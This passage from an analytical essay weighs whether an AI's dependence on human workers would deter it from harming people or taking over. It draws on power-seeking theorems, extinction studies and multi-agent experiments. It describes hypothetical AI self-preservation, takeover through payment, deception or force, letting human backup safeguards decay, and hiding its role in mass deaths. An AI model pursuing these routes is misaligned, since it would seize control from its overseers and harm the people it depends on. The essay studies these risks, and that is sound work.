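To apply this reasoning to an AI on a network, suppose that the future can settle into 13 end states (the numbers here are invented). If the network fails, the AI stops and only one end state is reachable. If the network keeps running, the AI can bring about any of three end states under human control of the network, or any of nine under its own control.

The AI aims for the end state it values most. An outside observer who knows nothing about the AI's values treats the values of the 13 end states as independent draws from the same distribution, so to the observer each end state is equally likely to be the one the AI values most.

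| Future of the network | End states | Chance that the best one is here | Average value of the best one here |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails | 1 | 1/13 (8%) | 0.50 |
| It runs under human control | 3 | 3/13 (23%) | 0.75 |
| It runs under the AI's control | 9 | 9/13 (69%) | 0.90 |

In 12 of 13 cases, the AI aims to keep the network running, as the dependence argument requires. But in nine of those 12, it also aims to control the network itself, as the capability argument predicts.

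The last column assumes that each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of the highest of *n* such values is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is also the power of the point at which the AI enters each group, as Turner and colleagues define power. Three-quarters of these AIs would prefer their own control to human control. But compared with human control, an AI gains only 0.15 on average by taking control, less than the 0.25 it would lose if the network failed.

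The shares in the table depend on several assumptions. The values do not have to be independent, as long as no two are equal and every way of assigning them to the end states is equally likely. The AI must also care only about the end state and not about how it gets there. An AI that disliked seizing things would subtract that dislike from the value of all nine end states under its control. The example also assumes that the AI can reach any end state with certainty and without giving up anything it values.

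The result depends most on the invented numbers. If human control and AI control each offered six end states, each group would contain the best one in 6/13 of cases, and the AI would be equally likely to prefer control or leaving people in charge. An AI that keeps control cannot bring about everything that is possible under human control, because some outcomes consist in people governing themselves. If it could bring about all of that and more, no AI would have a reason to prefer human control.

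### From most goals to an actual AI

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised this argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show* and again in his 2026 paper. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that most intelligent agents would pursue it. He adds that an argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

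The dependence argument has a similar gap. A working network would help an AI, but it doesn't follow that the AI would protect the network no matter what it had to give up. The argument holds only if the AI values its continued operation more than whatever it could gain by harming people. An AI that cared about several things might give up some reliability to get something else it valued.

Thorstad also argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns the wrong behaviour. An AI that resists being switched off need not be setting out to disempower people, even though an AI that did set out to disempower them would certainly resist. In the theorem, power means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek that too.

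"Instrumental Divergence", a paper by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, raises a related difficulty. If power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, Gallow notes, the claim that power is useful is trivially true and therefore uninteresting (quoted in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). Thorstad reports that Gallow does find that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. Gallow doubts that this would lead them to disempower people, because a world with fewer agents to interact with could offer fewer options. He adds that a tendency to preserve options is not a tendency to make them as secure as possible. In the counting example, this amounts to disputing the three and the nine. Another philosopher, Sharadin, doubts instrumental convergence arguments more generally.

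In a partial reply, Tarsney imagines a "random agent" that reliably chooses whatever it expects to be best but whose final goals are drawn at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of values and has zero probability of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally. The agent's options in a given situation are a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome.

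Tarsney then compares pairs of situations. If one situation offers every lottery the other does and more, the random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Sometimes the larger set of lotteries contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, so the agent would have to give up some particular outcomes for others. In that case, he can prove only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one.

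These results give more reason to expect that an AI will want to keep running than that it will want to take over. An AI that no longer exists has only one lottery left. A surviving AI could get much the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival keeps that option and adds others. Tarsney admits that this argument is slightly idealised. Taking control of people fits the pattern less well, because the AI loses whatever only free and willing people can provide. Tarsney notes that nearly every real choice involves trade-offs of this kind, and concludes that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals.

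However, he also concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It would therefore support taking control more strongly as complete control became more achievable.

Thorstad's most general objection is to counting rearrangements of an agent's values. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and no other state at more than 2. Most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, so it shuts down. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad's analogy is that he prefers to help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. A different upbringing might in principle have reversed that preference, but he does not think he has the right values by luck. Listing more crimes he could commit against her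 would not make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training would not have the right ones by luck.

He illustrates the problem with an environment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. Once there, the agent does things such as counting sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would go there. If we accept this, we have an easy way to make dangerous AI harmless. One could reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but this concedes that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

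The objection is weaker against the claim that an AI would want to keep running. Even if someone described a failed network as 20 end states instead of one, according to which cities went offline first, the AI could not choose among them because it would no longer be running. The numbers for human control and AI control are more open to the objection, because the AI would still have choices in both cases and it is unclear which of them differ enough to count separately.

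Some of the replies appeal to training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that the theorems concern most objectives and not any fixed agent, but maintains that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking wherever they currently can. Its examples include goals that a system learns, under certain assumptions about what is compatible with its training, and systems trained in very small simulated worlds. Tarsney points out that the case for concern can hold even if some AIs do not seek power. It requires only that developers find it hard to be very confident, before they release a system, that training has removed the tendency. He is unsure whether this will be hard.

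The 9/13 in the counting example is therefore what someone who knows nothing about the AI's goals should expect. It isn't a forecast for a real AI, because developers have shaped its goals, however imperfectly. Training that made an AI willing to accept shutdown would remove much of its reason to seize the network, but it would also weaken its instrumental reason to protect the network. People's safety would then depend on whether the AI cared about them for their own sake.

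### Agents without long-term goals

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies only to an AI with final goals that extend into the future. An AI might not have such goals, though both sides usually imagine one that plans years ahead.

Turner and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the discount rate γ is 0, so the agent cares only about the next state it enters. If every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the number of options beyond that state no longer matters. In the counting example, suppose that the AI first enters one of three intermediate states: one where the network has failed, one where people control it, and one where the AI controls it. An AI with γ = 0 would be equally likely to prefer each of them.

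If the AI does not look ahead, the chance that it wants control falls from 9/13 to 1/3, and the chance that it prefers a failed network rises from 1/13 to 1/3. So it is less likely to try to take over, but it also has less reason to avoid destroying the network it runs on.

Most real cases would lie in between. Suppose an AI values each day 10% less than the day before. An event three days away then matters 73% as much as the same event today, one a month away about 4% as much, and one a year away hardly at all. Without people, the electricity would probably fail within days, so this AI would have a reason to keep the power stations staffed. It would have almost no reason to protect the chip factories, whose loss would take years to affect it, or to spend years building robots to replace the workers.

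A deadline has a similar effect. An AI whose only task is due on Friday needs the network only until then. It would have no use for a year-long plan to take control of the power grid, but it would also lose nothing if the grid collapsed on Saturday.

A modest goal can still be a long-term one, however. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could go on using more resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if using the resources had no downside and the AI had no better use for them, it would keep checking. The designers would have to limit the effort it puts into the goal as well as the number of paperclips.

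Tarsney observes that the language models of 2025 were not particularly agentic on their own, but that developers could build them into systems that make and carry out plans. He expects people to choose increasingly agentic systems, because an AI that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour and could be enormously valuable. If so, commercial demand would favour far-sighted systems, for which the arguments for fear and for reassurance are both strongest.

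## Which harms the need for people would deter

Premise 3 of the dependence argument is that harming people would stop or degrade the AI's networks. This would be true if everyone died at once, because nobody would remain to run the power stations. But many serious harms would leave the necessary workers alive and at work, so they would disrupt its networks much less.

### Sudden extinction

Much of the public debate about AI concerns human extinction. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI will cause it. An AI that depends on people would have more reason to avoid human extinction than any other outcome.

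In a post called *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, where TAI stands for transformative artificial intelligence, AI Impacts argues that both sides can lose a conflict between people and an AI, since the AI would soon stop running without people. The post responds to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

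A very capable AI might learn to do all the work itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but argues that the AI could not be confident of its skills until it had tried them. Robots with hands as good as human hands would greatly reduce the risk of failure but not remove it, because most people have such hands and still find it hard to learn a particular trade.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the risk could be. Suppose the AI must do 1,000 different tasks that it has never tried, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and that failing at any one of them is fatal. The chance that it succeeds at all of them is

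0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

One reader objected that AI Impacts overstates the AI's difficulties because it does not consider them from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious partial solutions. In the example, if the AI could retry each failed task once with the same odds, it would fail at any given task only once in a million times, and its chance of completing all 1,000 would rise to 99.9%.

Whether the AI gets a second attempt depends on the task. A mistake in balancing a power grid can cause a blackout within minutes, but the AI might have years to learn to make chips, because the old ones would keep working. A second attempt also helps less if the same wrong belief causes mistakes in many tasks at once.

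The AI could instead practise managing without people before it killed anyone. AI Impacts replies that people would detect this much more easily than a lie about the AI's goals, since it is hard to hide a chip factory or a private power grid. This reply is weaker if companies assign that work to AI systems anyway, because the AI would then practise openly as part of its job. In a January 2026 post, Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own activities once AI can do every part of the work.

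AI Impacts also considers an AI that does not care whether it dooms itself. Such an AI would probably lack long-term goals, and so would have less motive for a takeover. But AI Impacts points out that some people kill others and then themselves, and says an AI might do the same.

Two readers of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* drew opposite lessons from it. One argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would be competent enough to have made itself independent of people first, so the need for people would only delay the killing. The other worried about a much weaker AI that could seize data centres, communications and power but had not thought through the consequences. The need for people would not deter this AI, because it would not foresee that it would later need maintenance and have nobody left to provide it.

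### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 study by the American research organisation RAND, asks whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

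The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction from disease or climate change, but judged that causing extinction either way would be immensely difficult and could not be done by accident. According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction.

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
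2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to carry on without people to support it.

The fourth requirement arises because the last survivors would be hard to kill. Society would collapse long before everyone was dead, so even an AI that did not mind being destroyed would have to outlast the people who maintain it to finish its task. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records one optimist who reasons in the same way. This person expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop running and some people would survive.

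Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the human species, and that a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000. If Cotra is right that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, 800,000 would be far too few. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would have a strong reason to avoid disasters much smaller than extinction.

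Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to. The study also found that AI could cause considerable devastation short of extinction if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make the decisions, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

Critics of the study replied that an AI would not have to start by killing people. Those who seize power by force rarely kill the whole population, because they only need to show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, not counting those who died in the fighting of the previous days.

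The critics argued that once an AI was in control, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. It could keep people working while it built their replacements, and meet the fourth requirement later.

This reply assumes that control would last. The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because foreign armies defeated the occupiers. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no foreign armies, but until it had replacements for the people it needed, it would have to govern people who could still cut off its electricity. The critics are right that the need for people does not rule out extinction after a takeover, but the AI would have to keep control until the replacements were ready.

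### Takeover with people at work

Cotra similarly argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, but finds it plausible that they could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

In a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the AI researcher David Dalrymple estimates that human extinction is 10 to 20 years away, but that an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or "psychological parasitism", may be only one to five years away. On those figures, people could live under AI control for five to 19 years before extinction became possible. These are one person's estimates, but they fit the idea that an AI could run a society before it could replace everyone who works in it.

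A takeover would harm an AI that needs people's work only if people stopped working or worked badly as a result. Whether they did would depend on how the AI got them to work.

An AI that needed people could direct them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society run by AI, in which workers are directed through earpieces. Lee thinks this might be possible in theory a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he says it would work only if people were willing, and he hopes they would not put up with it.

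An AI that earned money, honestly or by fraud, could pay its electricity bills and the wages of the people it needed, like any other employer. Many technicians already take instructions from companies whose owners they have never met, and they might not know or care that an AI had become the owner. Gaining control this way would not damage the networks. No single payment would amount to a takeover, and people might not notice that they had lost control until they tried to take it back.

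An AI could deceive the people it depends on. Cotra mentions that AI systems might manipulate people into building infrastructure for them, perhaps in secret, as an AI does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. Secrets are harder to keep when more people are involved. But most upkeep wouldn't need to be secret, because a technician replaces a pump the same way whatever the data centre is for.

An AI that needs people's work could also force them to do it. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) concludes that ruthless invaders can exploit modern industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling them to collaborate. Many scholars had assumed that conquering such countries was no longer profitable, because nationalists would resist and workers would hold back their effort. Liberman's cases include the German occupations of Belgium and northern France in the First World War and of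 most of Europe in the Second, the Japanese empire, and the Soviet Union's economic relations with Eastern Europe.

This is the best historical evidence on whether consent matters, and it weakens premise 3, because whole economies kept working for rulers whom most people had not chosen. But the occupiers had their own soldiers, police and officials, whereas an AI without robots would have to recruit its enforcers from the people it meant to control. The occupiers also had industry at home, so they could tolerate sabotage and slow work in a conquered factory. An AI with no other source of power or chips would be less able to tolerate them.

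### Who could afford a strike

People who keep the networks running could threaten to stop, but the threat is weaker if they depend on the AI too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that still has the legal authority and physical means to switch an AI off, but finds this increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. If the AI ran a country's hospitals, banks and deliveries, a strike at its data centres would hurt the strikers' families as well.

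The outcome would then depend on which side could last longer. Many places still have people who remember how to work without the AI, which gives humans an advantage while it lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists ways to preserve this advantage, including independent backup systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. An AI that intended to take control would have a reason to let these safeguards decay, and budget cuts might also weaken them.

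The threat also weakens as the number of necessary people falls. Cotra asks whether millions of robots might one day need only a few thousand human workers for the remaining tasks, but Lee doubts it because those tasks are spread all over the world. Cotra argues that the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters a great deal, because an AI that needed only thousands or hundreds might manage with people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

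An AI that needed ten million workers across many countries would have to keep them supplied with food, housing, medicine and transport, and probably keep the peace between their governments. This comes close to the well-run world that *Why AI Won't Kill Us All* predicts. A thousand workers, by contrast, could live on a few guarded sites if the work could be concentrated there. Each would have more bargaining power than one of ten million workers, because the AI could hardly replace them, but the other eight billion people would have no bargaining power.

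### Mass death

Mass death affects the networks very differently depending on who dies. If it struck at random, it would do more damage than the number of survivors suggests, because a repair often takes several people with different skills. Suppose that a repair needs five specialists, that only one person nearby can fill each role, and that half the population dies at random. The chance that all five survive is 1/32, or about 3%. If two people could fill each role, the chance that at least one of the two survives is three-quarters, and the chance of a complete team is

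0.75^5 ≈ 0.24

Half the people would be alive, but fewer than a quarter of the teams would still be complete. The survivors could train replacements only if the power stayed on or came back in time.

Mass death that spared the necessary workers would harm the AI far less. Cotra's guess implies that the networks need only about 1% of the people now alive. If that is right, premise 3, read literally, would not protect the other 99%.

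Even if an AI needed only 1% of people to keep it running, killing the other 99% would at present put it at risk, because the workers it needs rely on the wider economy. They also have parents, children and friends among the 99%. If they learned that the AI was responsible for the deaths, many would stop work or sabotage the equipment, even at great risk to themselves. The AI would have to hide its role or convince people that someone else was to blame. It might also gain little from the deaths, since most people are no threat to it and don't take its electricity.

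Some people might threaten the AI, though. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a problem for the first. That gives an AI a reason to act against people even if that somewhat damaged its networks. AI researchers are the people most able to build a rival, and the grid would run without them. Chip engineers are a harder case for the AI because it needs them, but they could also help equip a rival. While it needed them, its safest course might be to control what they made.

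### Groups the networks do not need

The need for people also gives no general protection to those whose work has nothing to do with the networks. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) offers a formal condition that helps to show why. In its model, a mutually beneficial relationship between people and AI lasts only while

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > the share of resources people need

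The condition is about humanity as a whole, but an AI could make the same comparison for one group at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cities each use 10 units of resources that the AI wants, and that it would lose 5 units in a conflict with either. The first city makes power equipment worth 8 units to the AI. Taking that city's resources would make the AI lose 13 units to gain 10, so it leaves the city alone. The second city's work is worth only 1 unit to the AI, which would therefore lose 6 units to gain 10 and come out ahead by taking the city's resources.

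The second city would be safer if people in the first refused to work for an AI that attacked their neighbours. The AI would then lose more from conflict, perhaps more than 9 units, in which case it would leave both cities alone. People the AI does not need therefore depend on the solidarity of people it does need. The history of occupied countries suggests that such solidarity exists but often fails under threat.

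An AI's need for people would be least likely to deter limited harm. The AI could steal savings, blackmail officials or spread false rumours without losing any electricity. It would have a reason to avoid damaging power stations and chip factories, and perhaps the banks that pay their workers. It might also hold back for fear that people would switch it off, but this restraint does not come from needing people, because a self-sufficient AI could have the same fear.

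### Livestock

Defenders of the dependence argument sometimes compare AI's need for people with people's need for plants and animals. Nobody wants to wipe out wheat or cattle, and farmers make sure there are plenty of both.

The comparison with farm animals supports the claim that people would survive, but not that they would live well. Because people need farm animals, livestock now far outweigh all the wild mammals on land. Farmers decide where these animals live, when they breed and how long they live, and often keep them in very poor conditions because this makes food cheaper. They also routinely kill individual animals while maintaining the size of the herd. An AI could likewise need a human workforce without needing any particular person in it.

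Butler thought people would live well under machines, as horses and dogs do under people. Whether he was right depends partly on what the AI would need people for. Animals raised for meat only have to grow, but a horse has to cooperate with its rider, and a technician has to care about finding a rare fault in order to find it. An AI that depended on skilled, careful work would have a reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content. It would have much less reason to do so if it needed them only for simple tasks under constant supervision.

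People also differ from livestock in that they can understand their situation, talk to one another and plan a strike, so the AI has more to lose by mistreating them. But this also gives the AI a reason to watch them closely, limit what they can say to each other and keep them from learning how the whole system works. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* calls people in this position "the domesticated partner" and treats this as the outcome that people hoping for a lasting partnership want to avoid.

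The ratings below are judgements. They apply to an AI that still needs millions of people, plans years ahead and understands what it needs.

| Outcome | Cost to the AI's networks | Strength of deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Power probably fails within days, and repairs and chip production end | Very strong |
| Mass death at random | Many sites lose people they cannot quickly replace | Strong, and stronger the more people die |
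| Mass death that spares the necessary workers | Disrupted supplies, and strikes or sabotage if the workers find out | Moderate now, weak if the AI needs only thousands of people |
| Takeover by force, people alive | Resistance, careless work and the effort of guarding many sites | Moderate |
| Takeover through payment or deception, people alive | Little or none while the work continues as usual | Weak |
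| Limited harm to power or chip supplies | Direct but often repairable | Moderate |
| Limited harm to people the networks do not need | Almost none | Very weak |

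## Whether greater intelligence brings restraint

An AI's need for people protects them only if the AI knows it needs them and acts accordingly. According to premise 4 of the dependence argument, greater intelligence makes both more likely.

### Foresight, steadiness and goals

Greater intelligence might make an AI more careful with people by helping it predict the consequences of its actions more accurately or act more consistently in its long-term interests. It might also lead the AI to care about people for their own sake.

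Suppose an AI could save money by cutting safety training for the crews who repair its power lines. Without foresight, it would cut the training because it would not expect accidents to leave it short of crews. With foresight but no steadiness, it would expect the shortage but still cut the training in some months. With both, it would pay for the training even if it cared nothing for the crews. With better goals, it would pay for the training even if robots could repair the lines instead.

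The dependence argument works only if an AI both foresees damage to its networks and reliably holds back from causing it. If an AI foresees the damage in 90% of the cases where an action would harm its networks, and holds back in 90% of the cases it foresees, it holds back in 81% of all such cases. Raising its foresight to 99% would raise this to about 89%, and perfect foresight would raise it only to 90%.

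Fox and Shulman (2010) draw similar distinctions in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. Intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well because doing so serves its other goals, because it has acquired a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. They argue that all of these are insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for them.

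### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less" any level of intelligence could go with "more or less" any final goal. Chess computers illustrate this, since they differ greatly in strength but all have the same goal. The wording "more or less" allows for a few exceptions, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers often treat it as a claim about what is likely, and so exaggerate the chance of a hostile AI. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, in which each such pair is possible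 in at least one environment.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from goals altogether. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This describes animals better than AI systems, which acquire their abilities through training. Even if it held for AI, the values that came with intelligence would concern the AI's own survival and flourishing, so it would protect its own power supply but not necessarily care about anyone else's.

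According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence does not necessarily bring better final goals. This does not refute premise 4, because the dependence argument requires only that greater intelligence bring foresight and steadiness.

Premise 2, that the AI's goals require it to keep running, may not hold, because an intelligent AI could have a goal with a deadline. Greater foresight would not restrain such an AI from doing damage whose effects came after the deadline.

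### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The case combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. An AI would need general intelligence to escape control, meaning the wide range of abilities that people have, but at a higher level. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and Müller and Cannon expect that a generally intelligent machine could too.

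One answer is that instrumental convergence makes instrumental intelligence dangerous enough on its own. Omohundro's example is a chess computer that works out it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon reply that a program that only searches for good moves would never consider electricity. They compare it to a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, while a general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that can consider its power supply seems more like the general, and they think any line between considering that and questioning its goal would be arbitrary.

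They illustrate the distinction with an imaginary machine that plays Go. People who warn of extinction suppose the machine could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances. They do not suppose it could think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine could consider whether something matters more than Go, but it would judge any new goal by its present one and so would usually keep the goal it has. Häggström adds that intelligence includes the ability to reject false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins" to the machine, it will reject the statement that killing everyone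 is bad when the number of wins stays the same.

He allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might capture a paperclip maximizer, read its source code and tell it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximizer agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its own goal.

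Häggström also accepts that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He is sceptical that all three of these disputed claims are true, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if they were, people might not be safe. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. In that case, an AI would have a moral reason to replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure from the same matter.

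Some everyday evidence supports the idea that intelligence improves goals. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. But Dung rejects the conclusion that a superintelligence must have good goals. He argues that the claim that moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other rests on a misreading of the orthogonality thesis, and that current AI research gives further reasons to expect that a superintelligence could have bad goals. The people in Aaronson's example also had human feelings and upbringings, so they are weak evidence about a mind that had neither.

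The dependence argument does not require settling this dispute. If the Go machine runs on a power grid that people operate, killing them all would be a mistake, because it would not improve the machine's chances of winning. A machine that reasoned broadly enough to consider killing everyone could also consider who runs the power stations, whether or not it could question its goal of winning at Go. Müller and Cannon's general, who considers the whole war, has the kind of foresight that premise 4 requires.

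### Danger near the human level

The proponent of the 2023 version of the dependence argument also concluded from premise 4, in what the proponent openly called speculation, that AI is most dangerous when it is about as intelligent as people. Less intelligent beings, on this view, are more likely to make poor or irrational decisions, so a much more intelligent AI would make fewer. The proponent thought the dangerous period was already passing quickly and that AI's need for people would help protect them while it lasted.

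The conclusion does not follow from better judgement alone, because a more capable AI can also do more damage with each mistake. Suppose that each step up in capability doubles the damage a mistake can do and makes mistakes a third less likely. The expected damage then rises by a third at every step:

2 × 2/3 = 4/3

If each step instead made mistakes two-thirds less likely, the expected damage would fall by a third:

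2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The danger from mistakes would peak near the human level only if judgement began to grow faster than destructive power at about that level. The proponent offered no evidence that it would. The calculation also leaves out deliberate harm, which an AI with excellent judgement might do without making any mistake.

### Models that share a resource

Some experiments give AI agents a resource that they all depend on and will lose if they take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then learn what the others caught and can discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses.

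The agents can each catch ten tons a month forever, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If each catches 15 tons, they leave 25, which grow to only 50. Catching 15 tons each again the next month would require 75 tons, more than the lake contains. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, have the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times per model and counted a run as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in eight of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus succeeded in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. No other model in the main results had a successful run, and the smallest ones used up the resource in the first month.

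Most of the failures seem to have come from poor foresight. Piatti and colleagues found that most models could not work out how their own catches would affect the group in the long term. Results improved significantly when they spelled out the consequence in the prompt. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that this prompt told the agents the shared resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than the sustainable amount.

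GovSim provides some of the best experimental support for premise 4, since stronger models managed their lake better and foresight seems to explain much of the difference. But the models date from 2024, each had only 15 runs, and Llama-3-70B did no better than the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Good behaviour was also fragile. Piatti and colleagues found that the success rate of a group of four GPT-4o agents fell to 33.3% when a newcomer joined whose only goal was its own profit.

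A newer experiment, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the situation of an AI that needs electricity. It used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of one model each manage a site that has spare electricity by day and too little at night. They can store energy, cut their demand, add to a shared reserve or draw from it. Each is told to keep its own service running, and they cannot communicate or see what the others have taken. The reserve refills fastest when it is moderately full, so drawing it down too far also slows its recovery.

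All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate, but overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% higher. In the 20% case, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate, and the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds five and seven. Later in the run, the agents had to use more fallback energy, and the reserve lost some of its capacity.

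The models could have avoided this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what ideal agents would do if each round counted 5% less than the one before, so that a round 12 steps ahead counted 54% as much as the present one. A planner acting for the whole group sustained the reserve, and so did ideal agents who each cared only about their own service. The models behaved more like agents who gave the future much less weight.

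These agents had instructions to stay in operation and still ran down the energy supply they would need later. Having the goal of staying in operation therefore does not guarantee that an AI will preserve the resources it depends on. But the experiment did not compare weaker with stronger models, and two of the three models were small, cheap versions. It also cannot show whether the agents failed to foresee the shortage or foresaw it and took the energy anyway.

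### Reasoning and self-interest

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which helps them with mathematics and programming. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also helps them cooperate. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Each agent also received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally.

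If all seven agents join the same pool, an agent gets back only 1.6 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Each agent therefore earns the most in a round by contributing nothing, as long as nobody punishes it. But if every agent contributes as much as it can, each ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. Both totals include 20 tokens set aside for rewards and punishments.

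Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted agents that gave five tokens or fewer as free riders. They found none among the four older-style models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Among the reasoning models, the share was 69% for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview. For o3-mini, it was 7% at low reasoning effort, zero at medium and 30% at high. Groups of o1-mini averaged 39.8 tokens per agent per round, while groups of GPT-4o averaged 48.1.

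A free rider can come out ahead in this game, so free-riding is not obviously a failure of foresight. The reasoning models may have been better at working out what would benefit them than the models that gave generously. This counts against the idea that intelligence improves goals, but the dependence argument assumes that an AI will follow its own interests. A problem would arise if several AIs relied on the same workers, because each might leave the workers' upkeep to the others.

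*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents lose nothing by helping one another. Ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information and complete tasks by collecting the pieces they lack from one another. An agent keeps any piece it sends. All ten are instructed to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

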